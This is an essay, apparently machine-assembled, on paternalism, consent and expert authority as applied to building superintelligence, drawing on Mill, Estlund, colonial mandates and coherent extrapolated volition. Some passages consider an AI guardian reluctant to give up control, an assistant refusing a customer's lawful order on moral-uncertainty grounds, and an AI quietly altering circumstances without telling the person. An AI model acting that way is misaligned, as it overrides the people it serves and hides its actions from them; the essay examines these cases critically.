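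A defender of the immaturity argument will say that these people don't know enough about AI to judge. In March 2026, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. But ignorance explains the opposition only if people who know more oppose it less, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. Among high scorers, 79% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The test may exaggerate the effect of knowledge, because it included whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had read alarming news about AI would do well on such questions and would also be more worried. However, people who rated themselves as experts were more open to unrestricted development.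 Neither result gives much support to the claim that people oppose the technology because they don't understand it.

Most people also see the benefits. In the same survey, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, yet 64% were still not convinced it should be developed. Many respondents evidently saw good reasons on both sides but thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

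The gap between what people say about AI and what they do is harder to dismiss. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* finds that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. An economist might say that people show what they really want by what they use, and that their complaints are weak evidence of it.

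Using a chatbot does not show that someone opposes slowing or regulating AI, just as owning a car does not show that someone opposes speed limits. It shows that the person finds the chatbot useful now that it exists. One person who stops using it will not slow the companies down, and a student who gives it up while his classmates keep it only harms himself. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Associated Press reporters interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, uses AI to prepare her lessons and is frustrated that the president will not regulate it. Using a chatbot is also very weak evidence of what someone thinks about superintelligence. Heavy users do view AI somewhat less negatively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of them were negative about AI early in the year, compared with 46% of people who never use it, but only 23% of heavy users were positive.

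### Five reasons for building it anyway

Suppose, then, that a developer accepts that most people would rather it went slower, or did not build superintelligence at all, and carries on. It might give any of these reasons:

1. It will be good for everyone, including the people who object.
2. It will be good for other people, such as the sick or those not yet born.
3. Rivals would build it anyway.
4. Developers are free to innovate.
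5. Elected governments permit it.

Dworkin's condition about motive separates these reasons, because only the promise to benefit the objectors themselves can meet it.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", as Vox quotes it. If a company goes ahead solely because it believes that the 64% will be healthier and richer and will eventually change their minds, it is treating them as Dr. Doe treated Mr. Roe. But paternalism also requires interference, and training a model in a data centre does not by itself stop anyone doing anything. The interference comes later, if the technology changes people's lives in ways they cannot refuse. Patients could decline a cancer drug that AI helped to discover, but nobody would be free to live outside an economy run by superintelligent systems.

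Nick Bostrom has worked out a version of this reason in unusual detail. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive today. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, the condition being ageing and ordinary disease. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and everyone then faces only the death rate of a healthy young adult, they can expect about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, going ahead lengthens the average life when

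$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. His fuller models allow for safety research that improves with time and for people who care less about very distant years. Under many assumptions they favour moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The argument depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which is a guess about medicine that does not exist. A person may also care about things the calculation leaves out, such as whether her grandchildren will ever be born. Even if the calculation is right, surgeons need consent, including from patients who will certainly die without the operation. So although the surgery analogy makes building advanced AI look sensible, it also counts against building it over people's objections.

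People of different ages would also want different dates for advanced AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% now and a year's delay would reduce it. A 25-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying during that year gains from waiting if the risk falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying needs it to fall by about nine points. This gives the young more reason to be cautious, and on some questions they are. In the ABC News poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI is bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. That may have more to do with work than with lifespans, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. On superhuman AI itself the pattern is reversed, and Bryson Gillette found that supporters of building it were disproportionately young men.

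A developer who goes ahead for the sake of other people is not a paternalist. If the aim is to save a child with an incurable disease, the developer is making the objector bear a risk for the child's benefit. That may be justified, as taxes for hospitals are, but the developer has to defend it as a sacrifice rather than as something for her own good. The same applies to appeals to the billions who might live in a better future.

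The claim that rivals would build advanced AI anyway combines two arguments. The first is that restraint would achieve nothing, which excuses the developer without claiming that anyone benefits. The second is that the public is safer if the right people build it first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once said that people in democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than that of authoritarian governments. This second argument becomes paternalistic if it is meant to protect only the people who object, but then it repeats the promise that AI will benefit everyone. Usually it is also about national power or the company's own position.

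Suppose two companies would both prefer that both wait, but each builds because it expects the other to. Each can honestly say that stopping alone would be pointless, but that does not excuse them jointly, because they could agree to stop. In January 2026 Amodei considered slowing down untenable because of this kind of rivalry. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outside evaluators do not slow development by themselves, so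 the companies have so far promised less than the essay proposes. Still, once developers who ask for a joint slowdown are offered one, they can no longer say that competition leaves them no choice.

President Trump has not offered one. He has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This is the rivals argument applied to a country instead of a company, and it is not paternalistic either, since an advantage over China would not mainly benefit the Americans who would rather go slower. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". If he is right, building AI imposes little danger on anyone, and the disagreement is about facts.

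Developers who appeal to the freedom to innovate are claiming that the public has no business interfering, not that they know what is good for the public. Mill's principle supports this claim only if the activity mainly concerns the people who take part. Advanced AI might kill bystanders, so developers first have to show that the danger is small.

The appeal to government permission also doesn't depend on a claim about anybody's welfare, but the permission may be weak. According to Mousicos, Congress has passed no federal AI law, which means much of the permission is just the absence of a ban. Labow reports that 31% of adults approve of how Trump is dealing with AI, and that 39% trust neither party to do a good job of it. Elected governments may do unpopular things, but a government that allows superintelligence needs its own reasons, which will probably be among those listed earlier. It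 also has no mandate from foreigners, who would share the danger.

### Risk without consent

Critics who accuse AI developers of paternalism often have a different complaint, that developers are exposing them to a serious danger they never agreed to. This complaint applies whether a company wants to make money or cure cancer, and it holds even if no harm results, just as someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour wrongs him even if the chamber is empty.

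Not every risk can require everyone's consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving arguably passes this test because pedestrians also ride in buses and ambulances, the same rules apply to everyone, and insurers pay when something goes wrong.

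Advanced AI has more trouble meeting the test, mainly because the risk is so large. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 0.15% of humanity in ten years, so his estimate is over sixty times the average person's risk of dying in traffic over the same period. Insurance could not compensate anyone for extinction, and a few companies choose the level of risk for everybody else. Hubinger may be badly wrong, and a developer who believes the true figure is one in a million can justify its work much more easily. But that justification depends on the developer's own estimate, which the people at risk have little reason to accept. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious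 harm.

In October 2025 a broad group of public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the statement in full. The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, and the former national security officials Susan Rice and Mike Mullen.

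By listing public support separately, the Statement treats it as more than evidence about safety. Even if scientists all agreed that a system was controllable, the public could still refuse it because they do not want to live alongside it. The Statement does not define buy-in. If it means the agreement of every person at risk, superintelligence could never go ahead. If a majority in American surveys is enough, a small fraction of humanity would decide for the rest, and companies could try to win that majority with advertising. The most reasonable reading seems to be a threshold somewhere in between, reached in many countries. The support of 16% of Americans that autumn would not have been enough on any reading.

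### Who would a ban override?

A prohibition would also go against some people's wishes, including those of the 16%. One of them may have a fatal illness and would gladly accept a large risk for a small chance of a cure. Stopping him is paternalistic if the reason is that life with superintelligence would be bad for him, whatever he thinks, but not if the reason is that his cure would endanger everyone else.

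Supporters of a ban seem to have both kinds of reason. In the ABC News poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. A ban meant to prevent extinction protects third parties, while one meant to prevent dependence, the more common fear, comes closer to telling willing users what is good for them. But a majority may also adopt the second kind of ban to restrain itself.

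Legislators can lift a ban later, but nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligence that has gone wrong. That is a good reason to prefer the ban when in doubt, though it offers less comfort to the man with the fatal illness, who would die during a ten-year delay. The best answer to him is that nobody is entitled to a cure if developing it risks billions of other people's lives without their agreement. This answer gets weaker as the evidence of safety improves, so a permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be much harder to justify to him than the Statement's conditional one.

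## Does better judgement give anyone the right to overrule the rest?

Suppose most people do judge badly about advanced AI, and some smaller group, or some machine, judges better. The group still lacks the right to act on its judgement against the majority, which the firm in the pension fund example also needed. It needs legitimacy, the standing to make decisions that bind others, and a person can judge correctly without having it. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether knowing more than other people is enough to confer it.

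### Rule by those who know

Plato thought better judgement was enough to give someone the right to rule. In the *Republic* he compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they mock the one man who has studied the stars and the winds. Plato would have the city ruled by guardians trained for the job. They study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, spend fifteen years in junior offices, and begin to rule at fifty. They may not own land or gold, because Plato feared that property would turn them against the citizens they were meant to protect.

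This kind of arrangement is now called epistocracy, rule by those thought to know best. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jason Brennan, argues for it in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to jurors. Jurors who ignore the evidence and convict a man because they dislike his face violate his rights. Elections can also deprive people of their money, freedom or lives, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be subject to an incompetent electorate. He also thinks nobody is owed a share of power over other people, so in his view taking votes away from the ignorant wrongs no one if the results are better.

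One of Brennan's suggestions leaves everyone with a vote. Each voter takes a short quiz on basic political facts and records details such as age, sex and income. Statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government acts on the estimate. Suppose 40% of poor rural voters support a law, but 70% of those with top scores do. The statisticians would treat the whole group as roughly 70% in favour. This is much less like Plato's scheme, since it puts no class of people in charge. But it assumes that the high scorers differ from the rest of their group only in what they know.

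Joseph Raz gave a more careful account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, one person normally has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a hill walker in fog wants to get down alive, and her guide picks the right path 95% of the time while she picks it 60% of the time. If she follows him only when she agrees with him, she will still be right only 60% of the time, so she has to let his instruction replace her own guess. Raz thinks legitimate directives generally work this way, replacing the reasons they rest on instead of being weighed alongside them.

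Raz's authorities have narrower powers than Plato's. They serve reasons that people already have, and their reach varies from person to person. For example, an expert pharmacologist may be outside the government's authority on drug safety but not on other matters. In later work Raz added that authority extends only to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. That would exclude choosing a husband, even if a computer could choose better.

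This is probably the most attractive case for letting an AI system overrule people. If the system correctly predicts which choice best serves their own purposes, following it is like following the guide. David Estlund, a political philosopher who rejects rule by experts, concedes that if some people know what a society should do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to make it happen.

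However, the walker benefits only if she can tell who the guide is. If six strangers in the fog all claim to be guides and point in different directions, finding the right one may be as hard as finding the path. *Authority and Expertise* similarly argues that in a society with many different outlooks, citizens either have no good reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert acquires authority over everybody. Anyone who wants to defer to experts about the danger of AI must likewise choose between scientists who put the chance of extinction above 10% and scientists who think it negligible.

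### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund had tried out the argument in a debate with Bryan Caplan, the economist who found that the public's errors about economics lean in one direction. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund asks what would follow if whoever knows best had the right to make and enforce the laws. We could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that. He points out that the reasoning is no better when applied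 to economists, and it is hard to see why it would be better for AI developers.

Estlund thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views are not qualified, so people who think their race should rule other races have no veto. Many mistaken views still qualify. An atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows God's will, and Estlund thinks this doubt stops anyone from using Catholic doctrine to justify coercing the atheist, even if the pope does know.

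Estlund conjectures that no claim that one group is wiser than the rest could pass this test. If graduates were given more votes, for example, people could object that graduates have differed from others in race, class, sex and religion, and that any of these differences might have limited their moral judgement. Caplan had adjusted his figures for such differences. Estlund replies that we now know to adjust for them, but education may go with other biases that nobody has noticed yet. He doesn't claim that it does, but a reasonable citizen could suspect it, and that is enough for the proposal to fail the test. A citizen could have the same suspicion about Brennan's high scorers, or about the people who choose to build AI, who may have more in common than knowing a lot about it.

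Caplan was not persuaded, and argues in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people about too. In his view, economists who block a tariff stop the majority from bossing consumers, and if it is arrogant to rule because you know better, it must be worse to rule when you do not. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he adds that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspects that Estlund's test is close to a circular defence of democracy.

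Estlund agrees that majorities boss people. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that legitimate bosses can exist, and he rejects only "because I know best" as their credential. He doesn't think numbers alone give majorities authority either. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election and cost far less, but hardly anyone would feel bound by laws chosen that way. He concludes that part of democracy's authority comes from its tendency to get things right more often than chance would. It only has to be the most accurate of the methods that every qualified point of view can accept, even if some other method is more accurate. A citizen who loses a proper debate over a tax must normally still pay it, even if the tax is unjust.

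Caplan's objection still has some force. A libertarian might object to majority power over his shopping as much as to an economist's, and if his objection counts, the test rules out democracy along with everything else. Estlund responds with what he calls normative consent. Suppose you owe me a good deal of help and I ask you to spend an afternoon cleaning my garage under my direction. If it would be wrong of you to refuse, he thinks you come under my direction even if you do refuse. Likewise, citizens who would be wrong to refuse a decent democratic system come under its authority without ever having agreed to it. A supporter of experts could similarly claim that it is wrong to refuse the rule of the wise. Estlund has to answer that refusing is not wrong where the doubt is reasonable. His answer therefore depends heavily on which doubts count as reasonable, and he admits that this boundary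 needs more work.

He may also be wrong that no comparison could pass, since very few people think that being able to read makes someone a worse judge of politics. His argument is strongest against small groups with unusual values and a stake in the outcome, and AI companies seem to fit that description.

### Doctors and courts

The oldest argument for rule by experts compares it to medicine, where nobody would put an operation to a vote. Estlund replies that patients have good reason to defer to doctors, but that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Doctors do treat unconscious patients, but they presume consent, and they must stop if the patient wakes up and refuses.

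Courts are a harder case for Estlund. They bind people who never consented to them, judges are experts, and in many countries judges can strike down laws that a majority wants. He uses jury trials to explain how this can be legitimate. A properly conducted trial has to be fairly accurate, or nobody would have reason to respect its verdicts. If it is, even its mistaken verdicts are binding, within limits. Suppose trials reach the right verdict 95% of the time, and a private detective who studies the same cases is right 99% of the time. Her greater accuracy is a good reason to call her as a witness, but she still may not lock up a man whom the jury has acquitted.

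A judge's authority to strike down a law rests on more than her learning. The public, or its ancestors, created her office before the case arose. She must give reasons in public, and the people can amend the constitution if they dislike her conclusion. A law professor may understand the constitution better than she does, but he has no power to strike down any law. Similarly, in Brennan's jury example, a man convicted by a bad jury is entitled to a new trial, but this doesn't entitle the cleverest person in the public gallery to decide the verdict.

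Experts can have the standing to overrule a majority, but their expertise does not give it to them. Trustees who keep the pension fund shut have that standing because they act under rules that the members adopted and can change, whereas a firm that only has a better forecast does not. Preventing harm to third parties is a partial exception. If a majority votes to rob a minority, anyone may help the minority resist without needing a general right to govern the majority afterwards.

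### Societies in their "nonage"

European empires cited the immaturity of other peoples as a reason to rule them, and John Stuart Mill, the philosopher most associated with leaving adults alone, agreed that it could be one. In *On Liberty* he exempts children from his principle, and then, "for the same reason", societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage" (legally under age). Mill thought despotism was legitimate there if it aimed to improve the people and actually did so. The exemption ends once people can improve through free discussion, a point he thought every nation he needed to discuss had reached long ago. This is guardianship, or rule over people considered not yet fit to rule themselves, and it is meant to end once they are.

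India was not among the nations Mill had in mind. He worked for thirty-five years in the London office of the East India Company, the chartered company that governed much of India. According to The Victorian Web, he had risen to Examiner of Indian Correspondence by February 1858, when the Company submitted a petition he had drafted asking Parliament not to abolish it. Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown that year anyway. *Mill on India* raises the puzzle of how one man could write *On Liberty* and also work for such a company, and the nonage exemption explains much of this.

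Mill thought there were limits on how a guardian could rule. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he denies that "barbarians" have any rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one "at the earliest possible period". In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, he calls rulers who do not even aim at improvement "selfish usurpers". He also thought such rule tends to work badly. Foreigners have to learn slowly what any local person knows by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to mistake servility for honesty. Settlers get a hearing in London, but the poor do not. One people can keep another as a "human-cattle farm", he wrote, but it cannot directly attend to their good. He argued that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, while responsibility to somebody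 else is as likely to do harm as good.

Mill still concluded that India needed despots, but better-trained ones. He did not say how anyone would know when the Indians' own training was complete.

After the First World War the victors wrote a similar idea into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations applied to territories taken from the defeated empires and inhabited by peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being a "sacred trust of civilization" and put them under the "tutelage" of advanced nations, which would govern on the League's behalf. Former Ottoman territories were to receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone, and their wishes were to be a principal consideration in choosing the governing power. Governing powers would administer Central African territories directly, and could run South West Africa and some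 Pacific islands as part of their own territory.

The Covenant included a check that Mill's scheme lacked. Each governing power had to submit an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But each power wrote its own report, and inhabitants had to send petitions through the government they were complaining about. The article set no test of readiness for independence and no date for it. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 found strong opposition to French rule, but France still got the mandate. Iraq became formally independent in 1932. South Africa refused to give up South West Africa, now Namibia, which did not become independent until 1990, long after the League had disappeared.

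By 1960 enough former colonies had seats at the United Nations to reject this approach. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, which the General Assembly adopted as Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Under its third clause, inadequate "political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

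The colonial powers had arguments for going slowly. Britain pointed out that some 500 million people had left its rule since 1939, while the Soviet Union had absorbed 22 million. It added that fourteen of its remaining territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants each, who needed to think carefully about their future. Australia said that without its administration the people of New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of self-government. The Assembly voted down a Soviet amendment demanding independence everywhere by the end of 1961, so the resolution set no deadline. Nor did it deny that a people could be unprepared, but it rejected unpreparedness as an excuse for delaying independence.

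### A guardian with nothing to gain

The argument that a colony is not ready for independence might sometimes be true. The main reason to forbid it anyway is that the people who used it profited from it. In the United Nations debate, one speaker traced colonial expansion to the need for raw materials, markets and strategic ports. A power that wants these things, and also decides when its subjects are ready for independence, will tend to find that they are not ready.

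A guardian's report that a people is not ready for self-rule can be much less reliable if he gains from delay. Suppose half of all dependent peoples are ready. An honest guardian reports "not ready" for about 90% of the unready peoples and, by mistake, for about 10% of the ready ones, so his "not ready" reports are true about 90% of the time. A guardian who gains from delay reports "not ready" for all the unready peoples and 90% of the ready ones, so his are true only about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% we would assume without any report. Ignoring such reports altogether, as Resolution 1514 in effect requires, loses very little information.

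A supporter of the immaturity argument can answer that this record is evidence against greedy guardians, and that an AI system would have no use for rubber or ports. This is a fair answer to part of the objection. The figures above support listening to the honest guardian, and if an AI system's judgements about human readiness were both accurate and disinterested, the colonial record would give little reason to ignore them.

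But Mill gave this answer long before AI, when he claimed that the East India Company in its last years had no interests to consider except those of the governed, and that its power to profit from misgovernment had shrunk to a "singularly small amount". This was partly true, because from 1833 its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5% a year, so taking more from India would not have paid them more. The dividend and the officials' salaries still came out of Indian revenues, however, which gave the company a strong reason to keep ruling even if it had little reason to rule badly. Mill, who had drawn one of those salaries for most of his life, does not seem to have noticed this. An AI company that gave up all profit from its system's decisions would similarly overlook its own interest in keeping the system in charge if its importance depended on it.

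Even a guardian with no stake in keeping control would probably wait too long to give it up. If it gives up control too early and disaster follows, everybody can see the mistake, but if it keeps control for twenty unnecessary years, nobody can point to the things people would otherwise have done. A conscientious guardian that wants to avoid causing visible disasters will therefore tend to delay, as cautious officials often do.

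Mill's complaint about responsibility also applies to rulers who aren't greedy, because a government that the governed cannot dismiss loses its best source of information about its own mistakes. An AI system might know far more about the people it governed than any colonial official did, which would weaken Mill's point about ignorant foreigners. But it would still be judging its own performance unless somebody else could overrule it.

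### Becoming fit by practice

A guardian also has trouble finding out whether a ward is ready, because people governed by someone else have no chance to show that they can govern themselves. Immanuel Kant went further and blamed the guardians for keeping people immature. His 1784 essay on enlightenment described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and his German word for it, like Mill's "nonage", comes from the law of minors. Kant wrote that guardians warn people how dangerous it is to walk alone, though people would learn to walk after a few falls. In his 1793 book on religion, he objected to clever men who call a people "not ripe" for freedom, arguing that nobody can ripen for freedom without first being free. He admitted that the first attempts would be crude, and more dangerous than life under orders.

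The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about countries in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999). He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a country is fit for democracy, because countries become fit through democracy. One of his reasons is that people work out what they value partly by arguing about it in public, so if a guardian forbids the argument until their values mature, they may never mature. Mill nearly reached the same conclusion. In *On Liberty* he attributes what good sense humanity has to people's ability to correct their errors "by discussion and experience", but he gives no good reason to think Indians needed discussion and experience any less than others did.

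Sen's best-known evidence is his finding that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. This is better evidence that rulers behave well when voters can punish them than that voters grow wiser. India's elections are slightly better evidence that voters learn. Fewer than one Indian in five could read when the country held its first general election in 1951–52, and in 1977 the voters removed a prime minister who had suspended many of their liberties. Ghana and Nigeria, by contrast, both had military coups within ten years of independence. We can't know how these countries would have fared under longer tutelage, so the record does not prove Kant and Sen right, but it doesn't support the view that literate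 people make good citizens and everyone else needs a guardian.

Their argument is weakest where a mistake can be fatal. Children can learn to walk by falling because their falls are rarely serious. Suppose a people has a 20% chance of making a serious mistake the first time it takes a certain kind of decision, and practice halves the chance each time after that. On average it will make only 0.4 such mistakes in total, which is acceptable for the sake of learning if it can recover from them. But if any one of them would destroy it, it has about a 35% chance of being destroyed. Releasing a superintelligence that nobody can switch off could be a fatal mistake, so it is not a sensible way to learn, however much we trust people to learn from experience.

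Decisions that can't be undone still don't justify a guardian, because people can put them off and practise on related decisions that they can reverse, such as who pays when a weaker AI system does harm, or which jobs to give it. The practice may not transfer well, since rules for chatbots are only distantly related to rules for superintelligence, and delay can also do harm, as it would to the man with the fatal illness. But handing power to a guardian whom nobody can later remove can't be undone either, so it calls for the same caution.

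### The same dispute about alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the right goals and rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, by the philosophers Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, applies the argument about experts to alignment. It separates the technical problem of getting a system to follow rules from the normative problem of choosing the rules. An epistocratic approach chooses the rules by consulting moral theories or moral experts, and a democratic one by asking the people the system affects.

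Confusing the two problems makes some methods look more democratic than they are. One common method trains a model on many human ratings of its answers, and another trains it on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum count both as technical methods, and either can be used with either approach. A company can collect ratings from ten thousand people and still have its own staff decide what counts as a good rating, or it can let the public write the list of principles.

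Some reasons for democratic control are instrumental, meaning they concern results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups may get closer to the truth. Steingrüber and Baum think both claims need more support than they usually get. People sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. A large panel of experts could also hold its own vote and gain the advantage that Condorcet's theorem gives large groups. Relying on the theorem is also hard to reconcile with a common motive for a democratic approach, which is doubt about whether moral questions have correct answers.

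Non-instrumental reasons against epistocratic alignment would hold even if the experts' rules produced better results. Critics fear that it would impose values on people, or even dominate them (subject them to a power that could interfere at will). Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this concern is about coercion. For example, a self-driving car that refuses to exceed a certain speed forces its passenger to go slower without giving him an order. Experts might be able to justify such coercion if they could prove that their rules were correct, but reasonable people disagree deeply about values and nobody has such a proof. Supporters of a democratic approach hope that giving everyone a fair say can justify the rules without one.

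To make this argument work, a supporter of democratic control has to establish four things:

- An AI system's rules can really coerce its users.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it.
- Experts have no other way to avoid or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all of them. A shopping assistant that refuses to order meat, for example, coerces nobody who can still buy it from a butcher. There is also some tension between being unsure about values in general and being sure that coercion is wrong, though people can be more certain of some values than of others. A democratic process needs rules, such as one vote each, and a person who reasonably rejects these rules has no reason to accept the result. This objection is very close to Caplan's charge of circularity. Finally, people who disagree deeply may agree only on a bare minimum, and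 if designers have to decide the rest themselves, they are again coercing people.

Experts also have a possible justification that needs no proof of the correct morality. They can treat moral views as uncertain hypotheses and choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

$$EC(a)=\sum_i p_i\,C_i(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that moral view $i$ is correct, and $C_i(a)$ is how good act $a$ would be if that view were correct. Suppose the designers of the shopping assistant think there is an 80% chance that ordering meat is fine, worth 10 points to the customer, and a 20% chance that it is gravely wrong, worth −100. Ordering it scores 8 − 20 = −12 and refusing scores 0, so the assistant refuses, although its designers think the customer is probably right. The customer could well ask who chose the 20% and the −100. Experts can use the formula to be consistent about their uncertainty,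 but that does not make their numbers acceptable to people who would have chosen others. Estlund's question therefore applies to these experts as much as to those who claim certainty.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. They favour hybrids, at least for some uses, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same values. They divide setting an AI's rules into three tasks that different people can do: finding the relevant reasons, weighing them, and combining them into a verdict. In the pension fund, members might list concerns such as security in old age or helping their children now, and economists might add one the members had missed, such as inflation. Somebody then has to decide how much each concern counts. Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should do what, but Estlund's test suggests an answer. Reasonable people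 can often accept that economists know more about inflation, but they have much less reason to accept economists' judgement on how much a stranger should care about her children.

This proposal depends heavily on its safeguard against monopoly. The safeguard works for shopping assistants, but it would not work for a superintelligence whose actions reached everyone, because a person who disliked its values would have no alternative to switch to. Its makers would therefore be coercing people, and they would need a better justification than that they know best.

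## How does coherent extrapolated volition try to serve people without simply obeying them?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it were better informed and more grown-up. It is an attempt to specify a superintelligence whose makers would not have to claim that they know best. Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay describes what he wanted a superintelligence to do, and he warned that building it would be harder than describing it.

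### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks you for that box, but you know the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". If you hand over box A, you obey Fred but don't help him get the diamond.

We can explain what went wrong in several ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box, and would wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the diamond, and would have asked for box B if he had known it was there. These explanations all favour box B, but in other cases they can support different choices. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would prevent his disappointment and regret without getting him what he wanted.

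Yudkowsky lists six things you could do for Fred:

- advise him to ask for box B
- open both boxes and let him look
- hand him box B
- destroy box A with a flamethrower
- quietly move the diamond into box A
- let him take the empty box, so that he chooses more carefully in future.

Advising Fred or opening the boxes leaves the decision with him. Handing him box B overrides his request, and using the flamethrower removes an option. Both interfere with him, but a soft paternalist would allow this because he is only mistaken about a fact. Moving the diamond gives him what he asked for, but he will go on thinking that he guesses well. Even an AI that knew perfectly what people wanted would therefore have to choose between informing them, deciding for them and changing their circumstances without telling them.

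The boxes are an easy case because Fred would agree as soon as he saw inside. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might give up many cherished beliefs along the way. Different courses of study could also lead him to different answers. Even so, his present wishes bear on the question. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

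### The definition, clause by clause

Nobody can read a person's volition directly from the brain, so the AI needs a procedure for working it out. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic", and the clauses of his definition of coherent extrapolated volition describe what it should do.

The clauses "knew more" and "thought faster" correct only how people pursue their goals. "Knew more" applies to the example of the boxes, and "thought faster" applies to mistakes in reasoning. For example, you might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show you a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

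The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" also affects people's goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people one day. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Fred's volition therefore does not include killing Steve. The AI rejects something Fred wants by a standard that Fred himself holds, whereas the doctor who refuses Mr. Roe his drug applies her own.

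The phrase "had grown up farther together" means the AI has to model how people change their minds by living and arguing with others, rather than predict what each person would become alone.

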